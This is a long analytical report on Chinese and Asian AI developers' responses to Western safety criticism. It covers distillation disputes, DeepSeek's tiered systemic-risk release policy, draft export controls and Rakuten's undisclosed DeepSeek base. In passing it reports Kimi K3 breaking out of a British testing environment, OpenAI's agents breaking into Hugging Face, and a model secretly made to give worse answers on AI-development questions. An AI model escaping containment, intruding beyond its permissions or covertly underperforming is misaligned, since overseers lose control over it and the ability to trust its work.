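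China Daily was partly unfair to Amodei, who wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. But he asked for that cooperation while also asking Washington to keep China behind. Suppose American models are six months ahead and both countries agree to move at half speed. China would then need a year to reach today's American level, and the chip controls make it harder to close the gap. A Chinese developer could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still consider this a bad deal.

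President Trump suspected the opposite. He called the pressure for a government-led slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said it could let China overtake the United States. Amodei's proposal can hardly favour each country at the other's expense, so at least one of these complaints is wrong.

None of this meant that Beijing considered AI safe. The day after his remark about fearmongering, Guo called for stronger safeguards, citing TC260's new framework. China Daily itself argued that the two governments should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. Officials rejected Amodei's terms and his right to set them, but left themselves free to adopt similar precautions under Chinese rules.

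Nikkei Asia counted 16 models that Chinese developers released in one month around this time, and NDTV Profit took the number as a sign that they had little interest in slowing down. It's weak evidence of defiance, because developers must have started work on most of those models long before Amodei wrote his essay.

### The quarrel over distillation

American companies have also accused Chinese ones of taking their work, which makes American advice on safety harder to accept. OpenAI's suspicions about R1 were vague enough for DeepSeek to deny in a few lines. In February 2026, Anthropic made a much more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on the answers.

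That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. The accusation therefore depends less on the totals than on how well Anthropic linked the accounts to one another and to the three companies. Only Anthropic has the full records, so outsiders can't check the claim as they could check the names of 01.AI's tensors. The totals also don't show how much the Chinese models learned from Claude, because sixteen million exchanges could be a large or small part of a model's later training.

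In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. The agencies probably had grounds for the accusation, but they serve the government that restricts China's access to chips, so Chinese readers have little reason to consider them neutral.

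China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the industry. Distillation is common, and DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 into smaller models. But this doesn't answer the charge, because opening thousands of accounts under false pretences deceives the company whose model is being copied.

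Some Americans think that Anthropic has no standing to complain. Mark Suman, chief executive of the start-up Maple, said that Anthropic had itself "distilled" the whole web without paying royalties, according to *從AI安全模範變眾矢之的 矽谷反Anthropic聲浪漸起*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. If Suman is right, both sides have broken something like the credit norm, and neither side's conduct excuses the other's. But Anthropic does lose sympathy among the people whose disapproval might otherwise worry a Chinese developer.

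American companies are trying to block copying themselves rather than rely on that disapproval. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it was closing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, according to IT之家's *IT早报 1122* (2026). It had also made it harder to extract a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which is particularly useful for training another model. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, the success rate of attempts to recover this reasoning fell from 54% to 0.2% for old requests and from 22.9% to 0.9% for new ones. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the closed accounts may not all be Chinese. If the defences work, though, they will do more than disapproval to prevent copying.

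### Half of Silicon Valley defends open weights

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other American companies published an open letter supporting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. 聯合新聞網 counted more than 70 signatories from Silicon Valley, while The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an opinion piece, refers to hundreds of companies, including Meta and Hugging Face.

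July 27 was also the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3's weights. A Moonshot engineer who read the American news that week would have found most of America's best-known AI companies defending the kind of model Moonshot was about to release. British and American government testers had just reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The engineer could have ignored that report and still felt in good standing with much of the Western profession.

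The letter is only a partial endorsement of open release, because its signatories wanted governments to be permissive about open weights, which doesn't oblige a company to publish its own. OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed. Some of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them and Microsoft rents them computers. But a developer can easily find Western support for releasing everything, and nobody has the authority to decide which Westerners' views count.

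Amodei replied that Anthropic had never proposed banning open-weight models, and said that those without dangerous capabilities benefit the public. He worried that authoritarian governments would catch up with the United States and use AI for military advantage or repression. The American Conservative quotes a popular post on X that summed up his position as "Guns are dangerous, so only I should be allowed to have them." According to the magazine, he is lobbying for mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, either of which could make it much harder to publish a capable model.

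Critics could also point to Anthropic's launch of its Fable 5 model in June, when the company secretly made the model give worse answers to some questions about AI development. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and disclosed the restriction, but defended it as a precaution against misuse by foreign adversaries. A company can't add such a restriction to weights that people have already downloaded. After this episode, it is easier to take seriously Liu's fear that a few companies will decide who gets the best AI, whatever one thinks of his comparison to Hitler.

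### A warning from somebody who profits

Vishal Misra, a computing dean at Columbia University, thinks that some of Anthropic's safety claims don't hold up, and that the company could bring about regulation that suits it by frightening the public. He may be right about the motive, but the warning could still be true.

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when it comes from a company that profits from alarm. Suppose a reader in Hangzhou thinks there is a 20% chance that open frontier models will soon be very dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn of the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. A company that profits from alarm might also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise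 the estimate only to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%.

With these invented numbers, the reader is right to discount the company heavily, but the estimate still goes up. To conclude that open models are safe because Anthropic says they're dangerous, the reader would have to believe that Anthropic is more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true.

Some evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3 and test it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to publicise this. Forbes reported in August that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to attack as many as 100 organisations, according to NDTV Profit. The hacker used DeepSeek and Kimi models, which supports Amodei's concern. The hacker also used an older version of Claude, which suggests that closing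 a model is not enough to prevent such attacks.

Chinese developers have commercial interests too. Moonshot had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV Profit, and it built its name on open models. Claims by people at such companies that openness protects the world from monopoly warrant the same skepticism.

Zhang thinks that Chinese observers often misjudge what Amodei wants. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, she told a Chinese acquaintance that Amodei sincerely believes democracies must stay ahead in AI, and that he supports export controls for this reason. The man, who has worked around AI for years, found this almost too simple to believe. Zhang writes that Chinese political analysts tend to look for a commercial calculation or an organised plot. She is probably right that they underrate Amodei's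 sincerity. But his sincerity is no comfort to DeepSeek, because a rival who believes China must not lead has nothing to offer a Chinese company that hopes to, while one who only wanted money might settle for a licence fee.

### Would they listen to somebody else?

If Chinese developers mainly distrust American companies, they should be more willing to accept criticism from people who don't compete with them. A few cases suggest they are. DeepSeek answered *Nature*'s reviewers at length, and 01.AI apologised to a programmer who wanted only to use its model. Fangcun, the Chinese firm that tested DeepSeek's V4.1, criticised the model in a state newspaper, and no one dismissed the criticism as a plot.

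But these critics also asked for much less than Amodei, who wanted the whole industry to slow down. Renaming two tensors or adding tables to a supplement doesn't slow a company down. To tell whether the developers' responses depended on who asked or on what they asked for, one would need to see a Chinese developer refuse a request from Anthropic and then grant the same request to an academic.

The closest case to such a comparison is discouraging. The journalist Shakeel Hashim had no model to sell, but DeepSeek's next two reports did not respond to his article about the company's missing safety tests. He did mention export controls, so perhaps DeepSeek's staff took him for another American hawk, if they read the article at all. A simpler explanation is that they saw no benefit in complying, in which case a more trusted critic would have had the same result.

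Z.ai's conduct is evidence to the contrary if it published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 partly because CAISI had complained that there were none for GLM-5.2. A developer can dislike the source of a criticism and still act on it, especially when doing so also makes its product look better.

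## Why did Chinese developers begin to limit releases in late 2026?

On December 3, 2026, less than three months after Amodei's essay, DeepSeek published on its website the conditions under which it might withhold some of its models. Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai had already taken precautions with particular models, mostly against cyberattacks. The commitments that Chinese developers signed in 2024 had contained very little about stopping at any level of danger, so this was a real change. Foreign researchers had long asked for something like it. But China's Ministry of Commerce was also drafting an export ban, European law had begun to cover the same risks, and the models had become much better at hacking.

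### DeepSeek's conditions

The document is a 12-page summary of DeepSeek's policy on "systemic risk", the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models might cause. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx, reports that DeepSeek first restated its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and let customers keep their data at home. DeepSeek had described itself in an earlier document as "adhering to an open-source approach". According to Exame (2026), the company did not announce the closure of any particular model.

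DeepSeek will assess its models in four areas, which Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes:

- Cyberattack: whether the model can carry out attacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risk: whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain, spread or use.
- Harmful manipulation: whether it could persuade or deceive large populations, or sway people who make high-impact decisions.
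- Loss of control: whether it might depart from its intended goals and eventually escape human control.

In each area the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do so, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Because the answer can depend on how people get the model, DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its own website and API, which lets other programs use the model. Approval for the website doesn't authorise DeepSeek to publish the weights.

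Before publishing weights, DeepSeek must test the model without the filters that run on its own service. R1 had been far more vulnerable to jailbreaks without those filters.

DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the level does not depend on the model's overall benchmark ranking, so a model with a mediocre ranking could still reach the top level for cyberattack.

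| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters and approval by an internal committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
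| L3 | At least equal to the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

A red-line analysis assesses whether the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable. DeepSeek modelled its red lines on version 2.0 of a risk-management framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Guancha, DeepSeek defines five kinds of red line by where people use the model, who might cause the harm and what the model enables them to do. Phoenix's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

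DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. It will use the card or the accompanying technical report to confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results and explain the decision to release. Hashim had complained a year earlier that the documentation for V3.2 included no such information. Anyone can check whether DeepSeek keeps this promise by reading the next model card, but the margin of safety is much harder to check. Zhidx considers how to measure it an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

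### How a rival can lower a model's level

Because the levels depend on comparisons, a model's level can change while the model stays the same. Let s be the model's score in one risk area, O the score of the strongest open-weight model and F the score of the strongest frontier model:

- L1 if s < O
- L2 if O ≤ s < F
- L3 if s ≥ F

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 60 on hacking tests, when O is 55 and F is 80. The model is at L2, so DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. A week before the launch, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 65. Since 60 is less than 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only a routine evaluation, even though its hacking ability hasn't changed.

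The same can happen at the top. A model that scores 82 is at L3 while F is 80, but drops to L2 when another company launches a frontier model that scores 90.

DeepSeek's scores for V4.1-Flash, a model it released before the policy, show how much a model's level can depend on the choice of test. On ExploitGym it scored 15.3%, just above GLM-5.3 at 15.0% and far below GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.7%. If those two were the reference models, this result would put it at L2, by a margin of 0.3 percentage points. On CyberGym it scored 88.1%, above GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%, which would put it at L3. DeepSeek needs a rule for combining such results into a single level for cyberattack, and neither Zhidx nor Guancha reports one.

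There is a reasonable case for relative levels. If criminals can already download a model that scores 65, one that scores 60 adds little. OpenAI made a similar argument when it released gpt-oss. But developers who all follow the rule could together raise the danger, because each release that slightly exceeds the last raises O for everyone else. DeepSeek seems to have considered this, since it says it will record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to each harm. It is less clear whether the cumulative figure could stop a model at L1, where DeepSeek doesn't require a red-line analysis.

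For now, the strictest rule may not constrain DeepSeek much. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was months behind the best closed models, and ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. A developer that far behind will reach L3 only in an area where its model is unusually strong. The policy would constrain DeepSeek much more if it caught up.

### Who decides, and who checks

An ethics committee at DeepSeek oversees the policy. It has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Some of the people who would suffer most from a delayed launch therefore help decide whether to delay it.

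DeepSeek commissioned an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to assess a version of its V4 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published a systemic-risk evaluation on November 25. This was a meaningful step for a company whose last two reports had no safety section. But DeepSeek chose Concordia, which had also helped write the framework behind the red lines. No outside organisation has reported checking whether DeepSeek follows its own policy, which is a separate task from testing a model.

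Outsiders will find it harder to check a decision to withhold a model. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* points out that independent researchers have limited access to the inner workings of closed systems. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of an L3 model, those researchers will lack much of the evidence that would show whether it was right to do so.

On December 4, the day after publication, Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website without giving a reason. DeepSeek might have wanted to correct a mistake, an official might have objected, or the company might have disliked the speculation that it was about to abandon open models. Other people had saved copies, so DeepSeek can't easily deny what it wrote. Still, by removing the policy after a day, DeepSeek showed less commitment to it than if it had left it up for critics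 to quote.

### What the other developers did

The other companies acted on actual models. Ding and Anderson described their measures in November 2026:

| Developer | Model | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | In August, reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced its cyber functions before releasing it in early November |
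| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Took a similar approach to Tencent |
| Alibaba | The latest Qwen flagship | Released it without weights; Alibaba's recent models also have weaker offensive abilities |

Removing an ability from an open model is more useful than training the model to refuse, because fine-tuning can undo a refusal. A model that never learned much about attacking networks can give an attacker less help. The attacker could still train it, but would need suitable data and some expertise. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's founder, called removing hacking material from training data "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".

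Reducing a model's offensive ability also makes it less useful to customers who want to find and repair flaws in their own software. The companies tried to limit this loss by improving their models' defensive abilities. Ding and Anderson give no scores from before and after the changes, so it is hard to say how much offensive ability the models lost.

Alibaba's decision is the hardest to interpret because the company had changed course before and seems to be deciding case by case. Earlier in 2026, it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. It then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max and, like Moonshot, asked outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue, according to Webster. It again withheld the weights for its next flagship. Yet TechNode listed another Alibaba release on December 4, the open Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates a much smaller model.

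### The Ministry of Commerce

The Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits with some of these companies in the summer. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a July newsletter article by Webster, quotes a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the talks. The companies reportedly included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the talks covered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

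Webster suggested two signs that the government was intervening. A company that used to publish its best model might keep the next one closed, or an open model might come with limits that the government had required.

By November something like both had happened, but neither is clear confirmation. Alibaba had closed Qwen 3.6's top model before the reported meetings, which showed it could make such a decision for its own reasons. Tencent and Moonshot had limited their models, but nobody has reported that the government ordered them to.

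In October the ministry went further and proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Under the draft, "world-leading" language models could also face restrictions on overseas deployment. Publishing weights on Hugging Face makes them available abroad, so open-weight developers had a reason to reduce their models' hacking abilities, because a less dangerous model might escape the ban.

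This explanation fits the scope of the measures at Tencent and Moonshot better than any other, because both companies' measures dealt with cyberattack. However, Hy4 came out only weeks after the draft. That is enough time to adjust a finished model, but probably not to remove material from its original training data and retrain it. If Tencent did retrain the model, it must have begun earlier, perhaps after hearing about the summer meetings.

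The draft fits DeepSeek's policy less well. The policy includes manipulation and loss of control, which have little to do with hacking foreign infrastructure. Its L3 rule also restricts access to weights rather than access by foreigners, so DeepSeek could refuse a download to a Chinese hospital and still sell API access to a company in Brazil. A ban on overseas deployment might allow the download and block the sale. However, "world-leading" is close to the definition of L3, and a company expecting such a rule would have good reason to work out which of its models had reached the frontier.

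Beijing could have forced the change even without foreign criticism, but foreign opinion may have affected what it wanted. Webster argued in August that officials would restrict open models when unavoidable security risks outweighed the economic and reputational benefits. If people traced a cyber disaster to a Chinese model, he wrote, China might face recriminations like those over Covid. The government would then have a reason to protect the country's reputation, even if a particular developer didn't.

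Webster also reported a reason for officials to wait. Several Chinese experts had told him that American companies were ahead and would probably encounter new dangers first, giving China time to react. The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were the kind of warning they had in mind. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a July podcast, asked whether Beijing had any way to catch a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before a company published its weights. DeepSeek's policy creates such a check, but a company committee carries it out rather than the government.

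In September, TC260 published a new framework that described the dangers of open weights. In early November, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planner, said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers. A company that expects binding rules may write its own first, partly to influence the official ones.

### European wording in DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's wording is closer to European law than to the Chinese export draft. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in Europe, wherever the companies are based. They must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt them. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year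 later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to IT之家, DeepSeek's policy concerns systemic risks from its models' high-impact, dual-use capabilities. DeepSeek's L3 uses nearly the same comparison as the Act, since it begins where a model matches the frontier.

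The EU's code of practice, which explains how companies can comply, requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek chose the same four, except that its last category covers only chemical and biological risks. It also follows the code closely in describing manipulation as targeting large populations and high-impact decision-makers.

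The match on manipulation is particularly informative because DeepSeek could not have copied it from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which did not cover manipulation. DeepSeek's procedure also resembles one published by METR (2025), an American research organisation that tests AI models. METR based its example of a safety framework on the European code and a Californian law. Under this framework, a developer compares its test results with "systemic risk tiers" and then checks whether its safeguards are good enough for the measured risk. DeepSeek does much the same with its three levels.

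So many similarities are strong evidence that European terms reached DeepSeek's policy, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek feared a fine. Neither Zhidx's account nor Guancha's mentions the Act. The terms could have come through the Chinese framework on which DeepSeek based its red lines, in which case DeepSeek may have written the policy without consulting the European texts. Chinese regulators, who worry about public opinion, would also have their own reasons to welcome a rule on manipulation.

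The Act explains much less of what the other companies did. A developer that wanted to satisfy the European code would have to assess all four risks, but Tencent and Moonshot reportedly weakened only their models' cyber abilities. Alibaba would still have to comply with the Act if it offered a closed model in Europe through its API.

If DeepSeek did follow the code, foreign experts influenced it indirectly. Independent specialists, many of them academics, led the drafting of the code, and some of its ideas came from the safety research that Western critics cite. Their views gained legal force once the European Commission accepted the code as a way to comply with the Act. DeepSeek might have adopted those views even if it did not care about the specialists' approval.

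### Expert judgement and international discussion

DeepSeek says in the policy that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion, according to Actualno. This is one of the clearest statements by a Chinese developer that it recognises a norm of restraint from outside the company. That norm is not necessarily Western, though, since Chinese scientists helped draft international red lines in Beijing in 2024.

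The policy also fills a gap in the Chinese commitments that DeepSeek signed in 2024, which put much less emphasis on red lines than the Seoul text did. Two years later, DeepSeek had followed a Chinese framework in setting red lines and planning for models that might cross them. This is roughly how Acharya would expect a foreign norm to spread.

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had already run internal evaluations of such risks without publishing the results. Hashim's complaint about V3.2, which came out that December, therefore can't have prompted those evaluations. In 2026, DeepSeek added a public rule for acting on the results and a promise to publish some of them. The complaint could still have contributed to that rule, since a company might plausibly take a year to write one.

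News from American companies came too late to explain why DeepSeek drafted its document, though it may have affected the date. Zhidx reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on December 1 that they would slow some of their work for safety. DeepSeek can hardly have chosen its risk areas, written 12 pages and set up a committee in two days. But Guancha reports that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January. Liu and others in China had suspected that restraint would leave Anthropic in control, so Anthropic's delay of its own model lets a Chinese company take precautions without appearing to give in.

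Moonshot's behaviour is a better test of whether foreign criticism affects developers, because British and American government testers had named a specific fault in Kimi K3, its weak safeguards against cyberattack. According to Ding and Anderson, K3 also broke out of a British testing environment, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Moonshot published the weights anyway, then reduced the cyber abilities of K3.1 Pro.

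The change came after the testers' criticism and addressed the danger they had identified, so they may well have had some influence. But their published finding did not stop Moonshot in July. The ministry's draft ban was one important change between then and November, and it better explains why Moonshot acted when it did. Moonshot's engineers may also have used the British and American results to decide what to weaken.

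### Hackers who used DeepSeek

In October, researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson note that DeepSeek's models are particularly popular with hackers.

CrowdStrike's finding gave DeepSeek good reason to worry about its reputation and perhaps about how foreign governments would respond. It also involved identifiable victims, which Hashim had lacked in 2025. DeepSeek published its policy less than two months later, so the finding could have influenced it.

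But Tencent and Moonshot had already weakened their models by then. If reported misuse were the main cause, DeepSeek should have acted first and focused on cyberattacks. It acted last of the five and covered three other areas, none of which the hackers had made more urgent. The reports may have added to the pressure on DeepSeek or brought forward a policy it was already writing. Withholding future weights would not affect the models the hackers already had.

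### What a company gains by closing a model

DeepSeek could also make money from its rule. If it withholds the weights of its best model, customers who want that model have to buy access through DeepSeek's API. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia notes that this would make companies more dependent on DeepSeek's service. But DeepSeek could also lose some users, because companies that must keep their data on their own computers could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot.

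Commercial pressure began before most of the political pressure. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, ChinaTalk wrote that Chinese labs had recently been moving away from open source and that V4 was an exception. DeepSeek was then looking for outside money to train larger models and keep its staff, after losing researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and others. Liang's argument that open models can still be profitable depends on DeepSeek running them more cheaply than anyone else, and he might reconsider it if the company lost that advantage.

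The business explanation fits Alibaba best, because it has a large cloud business. Alibaba closed Qwen 3.6's top model months before the draft ban, and Webster thought business reasons were the most likely explanation. Its latest closure may have had the same cause, though by then Alibaba also had to consider the ministry.

Profit is a poor explanation for the weakened models. A company that cared only about revenue would have kept its model's hacking ability and sold it to security firms, but Tencent and Moonshot gave that ability up. Z.ai's review of GLM-5.3 took time and staff, although the company could also use the flaws it found for publicity.

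DeepSeek's policy is more ambiguous. The extra tests and model cards bring in little revenue, so a purely commercial company would have no obvious reason to promise them. However, the policy gives DeepSeek a respectable explanation for closing a model it wanted to close anyway. Outsiders can't see the internal record of the safety margin, so they would struggle to tell whether DeepSeek withheld a model because it was too dangerous to publish or too profitable to give away.

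### Models that can do more harm

Some developers said they were responding to the models' capabilities. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said at an event in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent released the weakened Hy4 that month.

The timing supports him. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release in the spring of 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. If UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in cyber ability is right, Chinese developers would reach Mythos's level between late summer and the end of the year, which is when they began to take precautions. The gap may be longer for Mythos, since K3 was still far behind the best American models in July. But Chinese models were clearly getting better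 at cyber tasks, as DeepSeek's rising scores on ExploitGym help show.

The models' growing ability would also explain why American and Chinese companies became more careful in the same year, and why the Chinese companies focused first on cyberattacks. Chinese engineers who watched a model build working exploits could see the danger without foreign criticism.

The models' ability doesn't fully explain the form of the precautions. If DeepSeek's staff considered only how much harm a model could do, they would have little reason to let its level fall when a rival published a stronger model. Ability alone also doesn't explain why Alibaba withheld its weights while Tencent weakened Hy4, or why DeepSeek's list of risks resembles Europe's.

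The increase in ability also makes it difficult to separate the other causes by date, because within a few months it gave hackers better tools, gave officials a reason to draft an export ban and made foreign warnings easier to believe. Without it, the ministry would have had little to restrict and DeepSeek would have had no reason to define L3. Each developer still had to choose how to respond. The ministry's draft is the most likely influence on the choice to weaken hacking skills, while foreign experts probably had the most influence on what DeepSeek wrote.

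Later releases could test these judgements. If the ministry dropped its draft and Tencent still weakened its next model, the export ban would look less important. DeepSeek's policy will face a harder test when one of its models first reaches L3 in some area and a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

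## Do developers elsewhere in Asia and in the Gulf respond differently?

Many developers in Japan, Singapore and the Gulf take weights that a Chinese or American company has published and train them further, often in their own language, instead of training a large model from scratch. The new model starts with the original's safeguards and faults. If DeepSeek stops publishing its best weights, some of these developers will need another supplier. Their governments often help fund the work because they want to depend less on foreign AI, so a developer may find it embarrassing to say that its model is based on a foreign one.

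### Rakuten's Japanese model

Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, released Rakuten AI 3.0 on March 17, 2026. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and said that GENIAC, a government programme that subsidises computing for AI developers, had covered part of the training cost. It credited "the best from the open source community" along with its own data and engineering. In Japan, Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) was a little more specific, reporting that Rakuten had started from an existing open-source model, without naming the model.

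Users identified the model within a day. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼*, drawing on a Guancha report, describes how Japanese users asked it about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The model gave China's position as well as Japan's. When asked about the war with China, it listed Japanese atrocities, including those of the army's Unit 731. Some users suspected the model was Chinese and opened its configuration file. According to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), the file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3", and its 61 layers and other dimensions matched DeepSeek V3 exactly.

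The answers about history were poor evidence, since any well-trained model should know about Unit 731. The configuration file was much better evidence, although it shows only a model's architecture, not where its weights came from. 01.AI, for example, had trained its own weights for Yi using Llama's architecture. But Rakuten had already said that it started from an open model, and few models other than DeepSeek V3 and its updates match the file.

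Rakuten had also left out DeepSeek's MIT licence. That licence allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the model, but Rakuten had published under Apache 2.0 without the notice. Critics called this "license laundering". King of Computer Media writes that Rakuten deleted the notice, while World Journal writes only that it was missing. An outsider can't tell from a missing file whether somebody removed it on purpose. After the complaints, Rakuten added a NOTICE file with DeepSeek's copyright line. World Journal relays the view that Rakuten had broken no law, which seems generous, because keeping the notice is the licence's main requirement.

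Japanese critics were angry that Rakuten had taken public money to fine-tune a Chinese model. The AI researcher umiyuki pointed out on X that Rakuten had openly credited the French model Mistral-7B as the base of an earlier release, and asked why it was vague this time. Other Japanese users complained that Rakuten hadn't even picked DeepSeek's latest version. In China the story trended on Weibo, where users made fun of Rakuten.

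Rakuten corrected the fault that might have had legal consequences but left the rest alone. It made no public statement in the days that followed. At ten o'clock the next morning, it edited its announcement to update the benchmark scores of two rival models, GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B and ABEJA-QwQ32b, whose names both include the foreign model they came from. The edited announcement still doesn't mention DeepSeek, and neither did Rakuten's model card in late July. The card for a compressed version, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, does name the DeepSeek-V3 architecture, but it sits under a separate account called rakuten-junliu.

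Rakuten had commercial reasons to avoid naming DeepSeek. King of Computer Media notes that Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank had forbidden staff to use DeepSeek, and that Japan's privacy regulator had warned that the company stores personal data in China. Asia News Network's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* adds that a senior politician had asked DeepSeek about the Senkakus and got the reply that they were "an inherent territory of China". The privacy warning doesn't apply to weights that run on Rakuten's own computers. But a nervous customer might not make that distinction, and nobody had similar worries about Mistral.

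### What Rakuten published about safety

The complaints were about credit and national pride. Rakuten's safety reporting was at least as thin. In the model card's one paragraph on limitations, Rakuten warns that the model may produce "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs" and tells users to add their own safeguards. The card includes no test results, so readers can't tell whether Rakuten's further training made DeepSeek V3 easier or harder to jailbreak.

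Rakuten is more forthcoming with governments. In April 2025 it submitted its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which cites American, Japanese and international standards, to a voluntary scheme in which companies explain how they manage AI risks. That October, Saito and Hirate (2025), in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, told a Japanese ministry's panel that Rakuten was adding guardrails and monitoring against malicious prompts. They also thought the way Rakuten develops its models left little risk that an attacker had planted harmful examples in the training data.

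Two months later Rakuten unveiled Rakuten AI 3.0, a model that DeepSeek had originally trained on data it has never published. Rakuten can vouch only for the data it added, and the download doesn't include Rakuten's guardrails or monitoring. A ministry official could learn something about Rakuten's procedures from the presentation, but very little about the model's safety.

### Developers that name their base

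Abeja, a Tokyo company, also received GENIAC support and built on a Chinese model, but it named that model in the title of its conference paper. In *Qwen2.5-32B/7Bの日本語継続事前学習*, 大谷, 服部 and colleagues (2025) describe training two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models further on about 100 billion tokens of mixed Japanese and English. To improve how well the models follow instructions, they then used ChatVector, a technique that subtracts the weights of an untuned base model from those of its chat version and adds the difference to the newly trained weights. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat Alibaba's own 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 overall.

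They also reported that the models sometimes mixed Chinese into their Japanese answers, and suspected that either the merging technique or Qwen's original training data was the cause. Because the paper names Qwen as the base model, readers can judge which of Qwen's other weaknesses the models might have inherited.

The Japanese state doesn't seem to have objected to Abeja building on Qwen. NEDO, the agency that runs GENIAC with the economy ministry, lists the "ABEJA Qwen2.5-32B Model" among the project's results. So public funding alone can't explain Rakuten's silence. Abeja sells customised models to businesses and had promised a small model that works well, while Rakuten had promised the largest model in Japan. Japanese start-ups also increasingly build on Qwen, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s Qwen gains ground in Japan’s AI model race*.

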